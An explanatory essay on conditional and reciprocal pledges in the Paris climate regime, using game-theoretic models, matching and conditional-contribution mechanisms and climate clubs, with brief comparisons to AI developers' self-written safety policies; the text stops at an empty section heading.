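# Conditional and Reciprocal Pledges in Climate Agreements and AI Safety Commitments

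## Pledge and review, and what it means to make a pledge conditional

Under pledge and review, each party sets its own commitment, publishes it and submits it to review, with no penalty for falling short. The best-known case is the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which almost every country writes its own climate plan. Many of those plans contain a conditional pledge, a promise that takes effect only if a stated condition holds. A government may promise deeper cuts in greenhouse gas emissions if richer countries help to pay, or if other large emitters cut too. Since 2023, several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have published safety policies that work in a similar way, and some of their promises also depend on what competitors do.

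### Why nobody wants to cut alone

A stable climate is a public good, which means that those who pay for it cannot stop others from enjoying it without paying. If Denmark burns less coal, it bears the whole cost but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, which is spread across the world. Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Paris*, call climate change a public bad because, apart from a few very large emitters, each country's future emissions add very little to the harm it suffers itself. Every government therefore has a reason to let others cut emissions, which economists call free riding.

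The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that whenever one of two countries cuts emissions, it gives up 3 units of benefit and each country gains 2. If both cut, each gives up 3, gains 4 and ends up 1 ahead. If neither cuts, both stay at zero. If only one cuts, it gives up 3, gains 2 and ends up 1 behind, while the other gains 2.

Each government does better by holding back, whatever it expects the other to do. Holding back yields 2 rather than 1 if the other cuts, and zero rather than a loss of 1 if the other doesn't. Both therefore hold back and end at zero, although each would have had 1 if both had cut. No world government exists to push them to the outcome they would both prefer. With nearly two hundred countries, the incentive to hold back is even stronger, because each country gets a smaller share of the benefit from its own cut.

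The model is a simplification. China and the United States are big enough to notice the effect of their own cuts, and governments have reasons to burn less coal that are unrelated to the climate, such as dirty air. Costs can also fall. Falkner (2016), in *The Paris Agreement and the new logic of international climate politics*, notes that the price of solar modules had fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980. Where a solar farm undercuts a coal plant, there is no dilemma. But many of the necessary cuts still cost money now and bring benefits decades later, and a government that goes ahead cannot be certain that others will follow. A conditional pledge is one attempt to deal with that uncertainty about others.

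### From negotiated targets to self-written ones

Governments first tried to negotiate emissions targets under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty that still provides the framework for climate talks. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave 37 industrialised states and the European Union binding targets, which averaged 5 percent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China, had none. The United States refused to ratify the protocol, Canada missed its target and withdrew, and Japan and Russia declined to take on new targets. As Falkner points out, the industrialised countries as a group did comply, partly because industry in Russia and its neighbours had collapsed along with communism, but global emissions kept rising.

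The Copenhagen conference of December 2009 was meant to produce a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. After two weeks without progress, a small group of leaders, including Barack Obama, Wen Jiabao and Manmohan Singh, wrote the Copenhagen Accord, under which each country would volunteer its own pledge. The talks run by consensus, and a handful of states, none a major emitter, blocked the text. Six years later in Paris, 195 countries and the EU adopted a treaty built on the same idea. Milkoreit, in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, attributes much of the turnaround to the Obama administration. A treaty with new legal obligations would have needed a Senate vote that Obama could not expect to win, so his negotiators spent the years after Copenhagen building support for a treaty without such obligations, and won China's support.

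Letting governments write their own pledges made it easy for them to take part. By mid-December 2015 they had filed 160 pledges, covering 187 countries and 95 percent of global emissions. Keohane and Oppenheimer attribute this participation to each state's freedom to choose its own format, detail and level of effort, which meant that refusing would have been more embarrassing than filing. But this approach left unresolved the most contentious issue, which was how much each state should cut.

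### The Paris cycle

Each party has a plan, called its nationally determined contribution (NDC), which it renews every five years. Article 4.2 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* sets out the central duty. Each party shall "prepare, communicate and maintain" successive NDCs "that it intends to achieve", and parties "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures, with the aim of achieving" their objectives. Mitigation here means cutting emissions or absorbing more of them. The article requires countries to pursue these measures, but not to achieve their objectives.

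How far the Paris Agreement obliges countries to carry out their NDCs was long disputed. Keohane and Oppenheimer wrote in 2016 that it created no binding obligation to do so, and Falkner wrote in the same year that a country that failed to follow its own plan would not be in breach of international law. The International Court of Justice took a different view in an advisory opinion of July 2025. It held that preparing and filing an NDC is an obligation of result, so a country that files nothing is in breach. Pursuing domestic measures is an obligation of conduct, which means that a country must make its best efforts, judged by a stringent standard. On this reading, a country can miss its target without being in breach if it made those efforts, but not if it announced the target and then did nothing.

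The Court also rejected the argument that a government may put whatever it likes into its NDC. Each NDC must reflect the party's highest possible ambition, and all NDCs together must be capable of meeting the Agreement's temperature goal, which the Court took to be 1.5°C. That collective test seems hard to apply to a single country's NDC, and the Court's advisory opinion does not bind states in any case.

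Review has two layers. Under Article 13, which covers transparency, each party regularly reports its emissions and the information needed to track progress on its NDC. Technical experts examine the report, and the party then takes part in a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress", in which governments discuss each other's record. The whole process must be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". Keohane and Oppenheimer criticized Article 13 for elevating "vagueness to an art form", and its procedures were indeed still unwritten in 2016.

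Governments have since put the review half of pledge and review into practice, though some fifty parties had yet to submit a first transparency report when the second was nearly due. A draft decision from the COP31 climate conference in Antalya, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), counted 140 first-round reports, 112 expert reviews and 80 parties in the multilateral stage. The conference never adopted the draft. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable nations rejected the proposed pact in the final hours.

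The other layer is the global stocktake under Article 14. Every five years, starting in 2023, the parties assess their collective progress, without grading individual countries, and the result is supposed to inform the next round of NDCs. In the first stocktake, the parties concluded that they were not collectively on track, and that holding warming to 1.5°C would require cutting emissions 60 percent from the 2019 level by 2035.

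The ratchet, the expectation that each new national pledge will be stronger than the last, is meant to close the gap. It rests on Article 4.3, under which each successive NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the current one. Some governments told the Court that this only encourages stronger pledges, because it uses "will" where other clauses use "shall". The Court disagreed and held that NDCs must become more demanding over time.

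Many countries have submitted their plans late, even though the legal duty to submit them is the firmest part of the cycle. Dunne (2025), in *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, found that 13 of 195 parties had published their new plans by the deadline of 10 February 2025. Changemakr's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026) reported that 45 countries still had no new plan in July 2026, and that twelve had ignored repeated enquiries from the Agreement's compliance committee. The committee's members could not agree on whether to name the twelve in public. By November 2026, the Antalya draft counted 167 new plans.

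The content of the plans is a larger worry. In October 2026, the UN estimated that the latest pledges would together cut emissions by 6 percent by 2035, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. The previous year's estimate, made before the United States left the Agreement, was much higher.

### The parts of a conditional pledge

In a hypothetical but typical pledge, a country promises to hold its 2035 emissions 15 percent below what they would otherwise be, or 30 percent below if it receives 10 billion dollars in grants by 2030.

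The 15 percent is the baseline promise, which holds whatever anyone else does. UN analysts call it the unconditional part. The step from 15 to 30 is the extra promise. Across real NDCs, the extra is smaller than this example suggests. Mongabay India (2025) reported the UN's figures for the 113 parties that had filed new plans by early November 2025. Their emissions in 2035 would average 32.1 billion tonnes, or 31.4 billion if they also carried out every conditional element. Some pledges have no baseline and depend entirely on the condition.

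A condition has to be specific enough for someone to tell whether it has been met. It is fairly easy to check whether a country has received ten billion dollars in grants by 2030, but a donor and a recipient can disagree indefinitely about what counts as "adequate international support". At Antalya, governments failed to reach consensus on guidance for the features of NDCs, which might have covered how to word conditions, as Chatterjee and Kung (2026) reported for the advocacy group Third World Network in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. For now, each government words its conditions as it chooses.

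In the example, the government that made the promise would have to judge whether its condition had been met. It would have to decide, for instance, whether cheap loans count as grants and whether money for sea walls counts towards a promise about emissions. The reporting rules help a little, because donors report the support they give and recipients are asked to report what they receive, which gives two sets of figures to compare. But Articles 13 to 15 do not give any expert team or committee the job of ruling on whether a condition in an NDC has been met.

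Article 21 of the Paris Agreement shows that conditions can be written more clearly. The Agreement was to enter into force only after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55 percent of global emissions, had ratified it. In effect, each early ratifier promised to be bound if enough others joined. The negotiators had fixed in advance which emissions figures to use, and a UN office did the counting. When the Agreement took effect in November 2016, nobody had to argue about whether the condition was satisfied. But counting ratifications is much easier than comparing the efforts of two economies.

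The remaining part of a conditional pledge is what happens if the condition fails. In the example, the country stays at 15 percent. The country might also receive the money and not make the extra cut. Under the Court's reading, it owes its best efforts, and the compliance committee cannot punish it.

### Three kinds of condition and two directions

A support condition makes a pledge depend on the pledger receiving finance, technology, or help with training people and building institutions. For instance, a government might pledge to close its coal plants ten years early if donors finance the replacement. In Article 4.5 of the Paris Agreement, the parties recognise that more support for developing countries "will allow for higher ambition", so a poor country that makes part of its pledge conditional on money follows the treaty's logic.

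A reciprocal condition requires that other parties take comparable action. Before Copenhagen, for example, the EU offered to cut its emissions by 20 percent by 2020, and by 30 percent if other developed countries made comparable cuts. No article of the Paris Agreement supports this kind of condition in the same way. It is also hard to reconcile with Article 4.3, because a government that publicly offers to cut more if others act is hard to describe as showing its highest possible ambition. Reciprocal conditions can also be unwritten. In February 2025, the analyst Niklas Höhne told the Associated Press that India would submit its target only after other major emitters had done so (Borenstein 2025).

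The third kind of condition depends on a state of the world. UNFCCC's *2023 NDC Synthesis Report* (2023) lists the amount of carbon that forests and other ecosystems can absorb among the things on which countries' conditional elements depend. A donor can meet a support condition by paying, and a rival can meet a reciprocal one by acting, but neither can change how much carbon a forest absorbs by making a promise. In AI the usual form is the if-then commitment, a developer's promise that is triggered by what a model can do, regardless of what other developers do. For example, a company may promise that if tests show a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model without stronger safeguards. The weakness of such commitments is that the company that trains the model usually also runs the tests that determine whether the condition is met.

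Reciprocal conditions can raise or lower what a party must do. A matching clause commits a party to do more if others do more. For example, a country might add ten percentage points to its target once its main trading partners adopt targets of the same size. With an escape clause, a party can do less than it promised if others do less, as when a developer pledges to hold back a dangerous model unless a competitor releases an equally dangerous one.

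A matching clause ("we will cut 20 percent, or 30 if others act") and an escape clause ("we will cut 30 percent, or 20 if others do not") lead to identical emissions whenever everyone agrees on what the others did. When the evidence is unclear, as it usually is, the matching clause leaves the country at 20 percent and the escape clause leaves it at 30, unless the country is allowed to settle the doubt in its own favour. Only the escape clause lets the country fall below its original promise. The Paris text leans towards matching, because Article 4.11 lets a party adjust its NDC at any time to raise its ambition and has no counterpart for lowering it.

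AI developers' published safety policies resemble pledge and review in both their form and the incentives behind them. Each company decides for itself which capabilities count as dangerous and what it will do about them, as Anthropic did in 2023 and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did within a year. It then publishes the policy, and outside researchers, journalists and governments compare it with what the company does. A developer that delays a risky model loses customers, while everyone, including competitors that did not wait, benefits from the lower risk of a catastrophe. Unlike countries under the Paris Agreement, the companies have no common renewal date, no stocktake and no equivalent of Article 4.3, which says each new pledge will go further than the last, so a company can replace its policy with a weaker one whenever it chooses.

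## How a condition changes what each party should do

In a simple example, ten countries of equal size can each make one cut in emissions. Each cut costs the country making it 4 and gives all ten countries a benefit of 1 each. A country that cuts alone has a net loss of 3. If all ten cut, each pays 4 and receives 10, for a net gain of 6.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by not cutting emissions, whatever the others do. If k countries cut, each of them gets k − 4 and every other country gets k. If one of the k countries didn't cut, it would get k − 1 instead of k − 4, a gain of 3.

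| Countries that cut | Each cutter gets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 42 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 54 |
| 10 | 6 | – | 60 |

Every cut adds 6 to the world's total. Real countries differ in size, costs and vulnerability, and an AI company that shows restraint may also fall behind its rivals. The example is still enough to work out what a condition can and cannot do.

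### A pledge that takes effect only if everyone cuts

Suppose a country can bind itself, for instance through a law its own courts will enforce. An unconditional promise to cut could leave it at −3. Promising "I cut if all ten cut" removes that risk, because the promise takes effect only when the other nine are cutting too, and the country then gets 6. In every other case it makes no cut, so it cannot end up below zero.

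If all ten countries make this pledge, all ten cut. If one then withdraws, the condition in the other nine pledges fails, no country cuts, and the withdrawing country's payoff falls from 6 to 0. All ten pledging is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no country can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. If the other nine had pledged unconditionally, withdrawing would have raised that country's payoff from 6 to 9. A cut has the same costs and benefits in both cases, but the conditional pledges make each country's cut necessary for all the others.

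Full cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is a world without any pledges, because a country that makes the pledge alone changes nothing.

### Would the other nine really do nothing?

Suppose nine countries have made the pledge and the tenth refuses. If the nine stick to their pledges, they do nothing and get 0. But they could lower the required number of countries from ten to nine, go ahead, and get 5 each. The refuser would then get 9, which is more than the 6 it would get by joining. If it expects the others to rewrite their pledges, it will refuse, and it has good reason to expect that, since the nine would otherwise give up 5 each.

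None of the nine wants to cut emissions alone. The threat is hard to believe because the nine can meet again and agree on something else, and governments meet at least once a year in climate diplomacy.

The same reasoning applies to the ninth country. If it leaves too, the remaining eight can still get 4 each, and it gets 8 rather than 5. Countries can keep leaving until five remain. Those five get 1 each, and the five outsiders get 5 each. If one of the five left, the other four would get 0 by going ahead, so they would have no reason to, and the leaver would fall from 1 to 0. Five is therefore the smallest group worth forming, and the only size at which the members can credibly threaten to give up if one leaves. A group of five achieves half the possible gain, 30 out of 60, and every country would rather be outside it than in it.

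In general, the number of members in the smallest group worth forming is the first whole number above the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to each country. If a cut cost 8, the group would need nine members and would produce a total net gain of 18 out of a possible 20. If a cut cost only 2, the group would need three members and would produce 24 out of a possible 80. This kind of cooperation achieves a smaller share of the possible gain when there is more to gain.

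The threat to do nothing is also much bigger than it needs to be. The tenth country gains 3 by refusing. If cuts can be of any size, the nine can remove that gain by each cutting a third less, which leaves the refuser with 6. If they cut slightly less than that, the refuser does worse than if it had joined. Each of the nine then gets about 3.3 rather than 5, a loss of about 1.7, compared with a loss of 5 if they give up altogether. The nine would still do better by going ahead in full, but governments might accept a loss of 1.7 to discourage the next refuser, and would find a loss of 5 much harder to accept.

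Publicity may make pledges more believable. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) draws on the theory of audience costs, in which voters punish leaders who go back on what they said in public. This seems to help the promise in a conditional pledge more than the threat. A government that broke its promise to cut emissions would look dishonest, but one that threatened to do nothing and then cut them anyway would have little to fear from voters who care about the climate. According to Aklin and colleagues, a condition could also backfire if people in other countries read it as a sign that support for climate policy is weak at home, and become less willing to cooperate themselves.

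### Matching other countries' cuts unit by unit

An all-or-nothing pledge doesn't allow partial effort. Under proportional matching, countries promise to match some fraction of any cut another country makes. A country that cuts one unit loses 3 from its own cut, so it comes out ahead if the others together cut more than 3 units in response. If all nine others match at the same rate, each has to promise just over a third of a unit for every unit cut.

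At a matching rate of 0.34, a country that cuts by one unit triggers another 3.06 units from the nine others and gains only 0.06 overall. Each of the others receives 4.06 and pays 1.36, for a net gain of 2.70. None of them wants to withdraw its offer, because the remaining eight offers would trigger only 2.72 units and the first country would lose by cutting. More generous offers are less stable. At a rate of 0.5, eight offers would trigger 4 units, which is enough for the first country to cut anyway, so each of the nine would be tempted to leave the matching to the rest.

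The economist Joel Guttman published the classic model of matching in 1978. In it, each country first announces the rate at which it will match the other's contributions to a public good, and then each decides how much to contribute. *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods* (Boadway, Song and Tremblay, 2006) solves the model for two countries.

Suppose a unit of the public good costs 1, Rome matches Greece's contributions at rate m, and Greece matches Rome's at rate μ. If Rome contributes directly, Greece adds μ units for each unit Rome pays for, so Rome pays 1/(1 + μ) per unit. Rome can instead subsidise Greece's contributions, which costs Rome m/(1 + m) per unit. Subsidising is cheaper as long as m × μ is below 1, so Rome raises its matching rate. Greece raises its rate for the same reason, and they stop when m × μ equals 1.

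At that point, the two countries' prices add up to 1. If both match one for one, each pays half. If Rome matches at 2 and Greece at 0.5, Rome pays two thirds and Greece one third. Each country contributes until one more unit is worth only what that country pays for it, so the last unit's combined value to both countries equals its full cost. This is the textbook condition for an efficient amount of a public good, and the countries reach it without a government above them. Danziger and Schnytzer later extended the result to any number of players.

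Boadway and colleagues assume that both countries keep the promises they made in the first stage. They consider this a strong assumption, and cite broken promises of aid and missed commitments under the Kyoto Protocol. They find that the outcome can still be efficient if only Rome can commit itself, provided it can promise a definite amount on condition that Greece contributes. The two countries then no longer share the cost in proportion to their benefits. The ability to commit can also do harm. If both countries set rates so high that m × μ exceeds 1, and each keeps raising its rate because it expects to gain, they can end up contributing nothing. They set this case aside because it depends on both countries expecting an unstable outcome to last.

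Matching by only one side has a different flaw. According to *Pareto Improvement through Unilateral Matching of Public Good Contributions* (2014), a donor gains by matching a recipient's contributions, but the recipient loses unless the arrangement includes a commitment device. This may be because, in the model of Rome (the donor) and Greece (the recipient), Greece contributes more when Rome raises its matching rate, while Rome reduces its direct contributions.

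### When one large emitter makes the offer

Before Copenhagen, the EU, a single large emitter, offered to cut more if others did. In the ten-country example, a single leader that offers to match cuts one for one gives a follower too little reason to cut, because the matching cut is worth 1 to the follower, which still loses 2. The leader would have to offer more than 3 units for every unit it got in return. Three units would cost it 12 and bring it only 4 in benefits, including the benefit of the follower's cut.

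Underdal, Hovi and colleagues (2012), in *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, reached a similar conclusion for real economies. They estimated how one major emitter's cuts would affect the cost of cutting emissions for others, including the United States, China, India and Japan. A cut by any of them made it cheaper for all the others to cut, which widened the range of deals that could suit everyone. But the savings were too small to persuade a government to change its policy significantly.

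The Norwegian climate research institute CICERO summarised the same study in its *Annual Report 2012*. By attaching a condition, the EU signals that others will get more in return for their own cuts. How much this influences them depends on the "exchange rate" between the EU's effort and theirs, and on whether they believe the EU would really withhold the extra cut. India and other developing countries want governments to divide the costs according to historical responsibility and the right to development, so an exchange rate that looks balanced in percentages can seem unfair to them.

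*Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (Helland, Hovi and Sælen, 2018) tested conditional promises in a laboratory game with one leader and three followers. It found that such a promise can help if it is credible and matters enough to the followers, but only when the leader does not take an outsized share of the gains.

A conditional offer may work better when paired with another benefit. *The Club Approach* (Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues, 2017) simulated how a climate club might grow among 141 actors, counting the EU as one. Every member had to spend at least 1 percent of its GDP on cutting emissions. A few enthusiastic members started the club, and the others joined only if they would benefit overall. To attract them, the club could offer trade privileges, promise that existing members would cut emissions further for each new entrant, or do both.

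Without trade privileges, conditional promises made a difference in only two cases. They enabled a club founded by the United States and the EU to survive by bringing in China, and they did the same for a club of the thirty most vulnerable countries. With intermediate trade privileges but no conditional promises, clubs covered at most 61 percent of global emissions. When Hovi and colleagues added conditional promises, every club covered between 76 and 80 percent.

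The ten-country example shows why the combination works. If every country that cuts also gets trade benefits worth 2.5, a country that cuts alone loses 0.5 instead of 3, and a matching cut by one other country is enough to put it ahead. Greater climate damage also increased participation in the simulation, whereas in the ten-country example the stable group gets smaller as cuts become more worthwhile. This is probably because the simulated clubs rely on enthusiasts and trade, while the example's group of five holds together only because it would collapse if anyone left. Hovi and colleagues assumed that all conditional promises were fully credible, which they themselves call "overly bold", and that members always complied.

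### Letting each country choose its own threshold

If ten parties each pledge to cut emissions only if all ten do, one refusal releases the other nine. *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods* (Reischmann, 2015) describes a mechanism that lets each party choose the minimum number of contributors it requires. A party announces "I contribute if at least k of us do", counting itself. In a group of ten, a party that chooses k = 1 always contributes, and one that chooses k = 11 never does. The mechanism then selects the largest group of contributors whose conditions all hold. It requires no information about the parties' preferences, and participation is voluntary.

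Everyone contributing nothing is a Nash equilibrium here too, so Reischmann asks where the parties would end up if they kept revising their numbers. He assumes that no party makes a change that immediately leaves it worse off. He also assumes that no party chooses an exploitable number, meaning one that could leave it contributing in an outcome that is worse for it than the current one.

Suppose eight of the ten countries are cutting. Two have announced "eight" and six have announced "seven". If one of the two leaves, the other's condition fails and it stops cutting as well. That leaves six cutters, too few for the rest, so the group collapses. But if one of the two lowers its number to seven, the other can exploit this by leaving, because the remaining seven will keep cutting. The leaver's payoff rises from 4 to 7, while the payoff of each remaining cutter falls from 4 to 3. Each of the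 two therefore protects the group from the other's departure by insisting on eight.

Reischmann proves that, under these assumptions, the parties settle only on outcomes that are Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing, and that everyone who values the public good prefers to no contributions at all. In the ten-country example, this means that seven or more countries cut. Six is not stable, because if all ten cut, the six cutters would go from 2 to 6 and the four outsiders would still get 6. With seven cutters, the outsiders get 7 and would lose by joining.

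A group of seven is better than the group of five derived earlier, and the difference comes from what a country expects after it leaves. In Reischmann's process, a member of a group of seven looks one step ahead, sees that leaving would make the others' conditions fail, and so stays. If it looked two steps ahead, it would see that the other six could lower their numbers, carry on and get 2 each, so it would leave. Governments that negotiate every year probably look more than one step ahead, so seven seems optimistic unless they cannot easily change their conditions.

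*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) reports the efficiency result and a laboratory experiment. In this version, each party either contributes or doesn't. Allowing contributions of any size creates a new difficulty, because countries can get stuck at a low total. Suppose each of the ten countries offers a tenth of a cut if the total reaches one whole cut. Each then gets 0.6, far below the 6 it could get. A country that raises its offer alone only increases its own cut, and one that demands a higher total before it contributes makes the arrangement collapse.

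Reischmann solves this by letting each party make two offers at once. A country can promise a tenth of a cut if the total reaches one cut, and a whole cut if the total reaches ten cuts. The smaller offer preserves what the group already has, and the larger one lets the country find out whether the others want more. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) develops this two-offer version further.

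*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)* (Heitzig, Oechssler et al., 2023) proposes a way to put such offers into law. Each country would pass a bill stating how much it will do for every level of effort by the others. The countries would then be bound to the largest combination of efforts that satisfies all the bills. The idea comes from an agreement among US states to award their presidential electors to the winner of the national popular vote once enough states have joined.

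In one example, country A offers to cut one billion tonnes of carbon for every two billion cut worldwide, up to 10 billion a year. Countries B, C and D then each offer 8 billion if the global total reaches 30 billion. The four offers total 34 billion, so all of them take effect without a treaty. If D had not passed the bill making its offer, the other three would have reached only 26 billion, and no country would have owed anything. The figures are illustrative, since 34 billion tonnes is about three times what the world emits in a year.

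The mechanism can handle other commitments, such as tariffs or payments into a fund, as long as each party promises at least as much when others do more. In theory, if the parties can coordinate, they reach an outcome in the core, which means that no group could do better by breaking away if everyone outside it stopped contributing. In the ten-country example, a country that refused alone would have to expect nothing from the other nine, even though they would gain 5 each by going ahead, so the laws would have to ensure that the nine contributed nothing.

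Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme depends on how binding the bills are, and they assumed full compliance in their simulations. They also see an advantage in letting a country hit by a recession change its offer unilaterally, after which everyone else's obligations would adjust. That flexibility protects countries from unexpected costs, but it also lets them change a threat once another country tests it. Countries that already act unconditionally are also at a disadvantage because they have less left to offer.

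Heitzig and colleagues also trained simulated countries to use the mechanism in a simple public goods game. The countries did significantly better than without negotiations but did not reach the outcomes the theory predicts. The team suspects that the learning algorithm was too weak.

### What countries pledge when each names only its own contribution

Most pledges under the Paris Agreement do not name a threshold or a matching rate. *A Theory of Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2022) models how much governments would promise in that case. In the model, each party proposes only its own contribution, and all parties must then approve the whole set of pledges. If any party objects, the agreement is delayed.

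A party that knew exactly how much delay the others would tolerate could pledge the least they would accept. Because it doesn't know, it has a reason to pledge more to make rejection less likely. Harstad shows that each pledge maximises a weighted product of all the parties' gains, and that the weight on other parties' gains increases with this uncertainty. The weights vary between pledges, so the pledges taken together are generally inefficient, meaning that some other set of contributions would leave everyone better off.

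In the ten-country example, a cut leaves the country making it worse off by a net 3 and each of the nine others better off by 1. If all the countries gain equally from the agreement, a country pledges its cut only if it values each other country's gain at more than a third of its own. A pledge can therefore respond to other countries even without an explicit condition, because a small pledge might delay the deal. But this pressure exists only while the deal needs everyone's approval, and under the Paris Agreement no country has to approve another's later NDCs.

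Pledge and review may still be a good procedure even if it leads to low pledges. In the broader model in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad 2023), the way countries bargain also affects how many take part and how much they invest in technology. Harstad argues that the model's predictions fit the differences between the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, including the move from one to the other.

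### "I will if you will": one commitment for everyone

The physicist David MacKay and the economists Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft want to keep pledge and review but change what countries pledge. In their proposal, governments would negotiate a single carbon price, and each would commit to it only if the others did. *The Fix*, a page on a website promoting the idea, describes a coalition that would raise the common price as far as possible every five years. A country could safely argue for a high price because it would have to charge that price only if the whole coalition adopted it.

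Suppose that the ten countries vote on a common level of effort between zero and a full cut, and that the lowest vote applies to all of them. A country that chooses only its own effort loses 4 and gains 1 from each extra unit. If the common level rises by one unit, the country still loses 4 but gains 10, because all ten countries make the extra effort. Every country therefore votes for the full cut. A country that votes high won't end up acting alone, because if another country votes lower, the lower level applies to everyone.

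Supporters of a common price say that ordinary pledge and review has no comparable mechanism. *Why Pledge-and-Review Doesn’t Work*, from the same website, argues that governments mostly pledge what they would have done anyway. Its example is China, which had almost stopped increasing its coal use by 2014 because of smog and then wrote the change into its climate plan. Reviewing such a plan gives other countries no reason to do more, because nothing in it depends on what they do.

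A common commitment can be a price or a cut in emissions. The ten countries in the example could agree on equal cuts because they are identical. According to *The Fix*, the Kyoto negotiators tried ten formulas for a common commitment on emissions, and none worked. A uniform percentage is unfair to countries in different circumstances, and a fairer formula quickly becomes so complicated that many countries object to some part of it. Supporters of a common price think it is easier to agree on.

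Countries would still want different carbon prices. Suppose one of the ten gets only 0.3 from each cut. Even if everyone cuts, it receives 3 and pays 4, so it votes for a price of zero, and under the lowest-vote rule everyone's price is then zero. The others would have to pay it more than 1 or leave it out of the agreement. Governments could also cheat by charging the agreed price while lowering other fuel taxes or subsidising coal, so reviewers would have to examine the whole tax system.

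The vote also gives a country no further reason to join. Once the other nine have agreed to a full cut, a country that stays out gets 9 instead of 6, as before. The common commitment increases members' effort, but the threat to abandon the agreement is as hard to believe as it was under the pledge "I cut if all ten cut". A coalition would need some other way to make staying out less attractive, such as the trade privileges that Hovi and colleagues studied. They based their club on a fixed share of GDP because they considered a common carbon price politically less realistic, though more efficient.

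A more basic objection applies to all these models. Aklin and colleagues cite researchers who doubt that free riding between countries is the main obstacle to climate policy, and who emphasise the balance of political power within each country instead. Underdal and colleagues also found that domestic politics tends to give extra weight to powerful groups that would lose from stricter policies. If the influence of coal companies makes a government treat the cost of a cut as 11 rather than 4, no promise from the other nine countries can persuade it to cut, because its benefit is only 10 even if all ten do.

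## Keohane and Oppenheimer on reciprocity in the Paris Agreement

A conditional pledge depends on the threat to do less if others don't act, and that threat is hard to believe when the countries making it would gain by acting anyway. Robert Keohane and Michael Oppenheimer found a similar difficulty by looking at how states behave. Keohane, a political scientist, had studied since the 1980s how governments cooperate when nobody can force them to. Oppenheimer, a climate scientist, had been involved in climate diplomacy for about as long.

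Keohane and Oppenheimer finished their article within six months of the Paris conference and called their assessment tentative. They had no doubt, though, that the Paris Agreement's existence alone would make no significant difference to the climate. It could work only by giving governments, companies and individuals reasons to behave differently. In their account, the Agreement depends on reciprocity, which is fragile because governments can exchange promises but have no good way to respond when one of them breaks its promise.

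### Agreements that have to enforce themselves

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions on a state, as it did on Iraq in the 1990s, but it rarely does. With no world government, agreements between states have to enforce themselves. Keohane and Oppenheimer borrow a definition from Grundig, Hovi and others, in which an agreement is self-enforcing if no member can gain by leaving or breaking it, even without outside enforcement.

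Some agreements pass this test easily. Once everyone in a country drives on the right, for example, nobody gains by driving on the left. Climate agreements have more trouble passing it because their members are tempted to free ride. Such agreements usually need reciprocity to hold together, meaning that a government that fails to do its part can expect its partners to respond in ways that harm its interests.

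This matters more when an agreement is expensive. A government that has spent heavily on cutting emissions is at a serious disadvantage if its partners do nothing, even if the deal would have been good had everyone kept it. Keohane and Oppenheimer cite an estimate by the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, that cutting emissions enough to have a high chance of keeping warming below 2°C would leave global consumption 3 to 11 percent lower by 2100 than it would otherwise be.

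Negotiation reciprocity means that governments exchange one promise for another while making a deal. Keohane and Oppenheimer think it is as important in climate talks as in any others. China's Paris target, for instance, came largely from its 2014 agreement with the United States. Enforcement reciprocity means withdrawing cooperation or some other benefit from a party that breaks its promise. Keohane and Oppenheimer consider it even more important, but very hard to apply to the climate.

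### Why governments can retaliate over trade but not over the climate

If a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) breaks the rules, other members can withdraw benefits from it, and the WTO's dispute settlement procedure exists to help them do so. A country that ignores aviation safety rules can lose landing rights abroad. Investors become more wary of a government that defaults on its debts or seizes foreign property. In each case the penalty falls on the offender, and people in other countries have their own reasons to support it. Exporters, for example, want their government to retaliate against a foreign tariff that reduces their sales.

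Retaliating with emissions works much less well. Suppose nine of the ten countries in the earlier example are cutting emissions and the tenth is not, so one of the nine retaliates by dropping its own cut. The tenth country loses 1, but so does each of the eight countries that kept their promises. The retaliating country saves 4 and loses 1, so it ends up 3 better off. Eight ninths of the harm to others falls on countries that did nothing wrong, and an outsider couldn't tell the punishment from free riding.

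The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the most important comparison, because the ozone layer is also a public good. Governments couldn't withhold it from anyone, so they threatened trade sanctions instead. Keohane and Oppenheimer think these threats worked because industry quickly found cheap substitutes for the chemicals. Few states had much reason to hold out, sanctions against those few would have cost little, and monitoring was cheap. Cutting carbon dioxide emissions means rebuilding the energy supply of whole economies. Sanctions to enforce those cuts would have to target many more countries, including large trading partners, and would hurt importers and exporters in the countries imposing them.

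Keohane and Oppenheimer think a climate agreement could also work by helping campaigners shame their own governments. Human rights treaties have this use even though they are unenforceable and governments often violate them. The difficulty is again cost, since cutting emissions is expensive, while most sponsors of a human rights treaty can support it at little cost.

### Why the EU had little leverage

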